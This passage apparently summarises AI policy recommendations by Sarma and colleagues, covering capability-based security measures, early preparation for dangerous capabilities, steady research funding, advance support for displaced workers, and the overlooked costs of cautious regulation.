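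They also recommend different evidence for different policies. Governments should base security measures on capabilities that models have demonstrated, and should plan for dangerous capabilities to arrive on the earlier plausible dates, because being unprepared would do far more harm than building a testing laboratory too soon. Governments should fund research and training steadily, since programmes that stop and start with each new forecast waste money. They can base help for workers on observed job losses and wages, but they can't create a retraining system or expand unemployment insurance in a few weeks, so they would have to build these before the losses appeared.

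Sarma and colleagues admit that caution has downsides people tend to overlook, because the medicines or businesses that a bad rule discouraged can't be counted and are less visible than a disaster regulators failed to prevent. Compliance may also be easier for the largest developers than for their smaller rivals. If the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations Sarma and colleagues recommend won't be ready in time, so they want governments to begin at once and prioritize those they can finish quickly.
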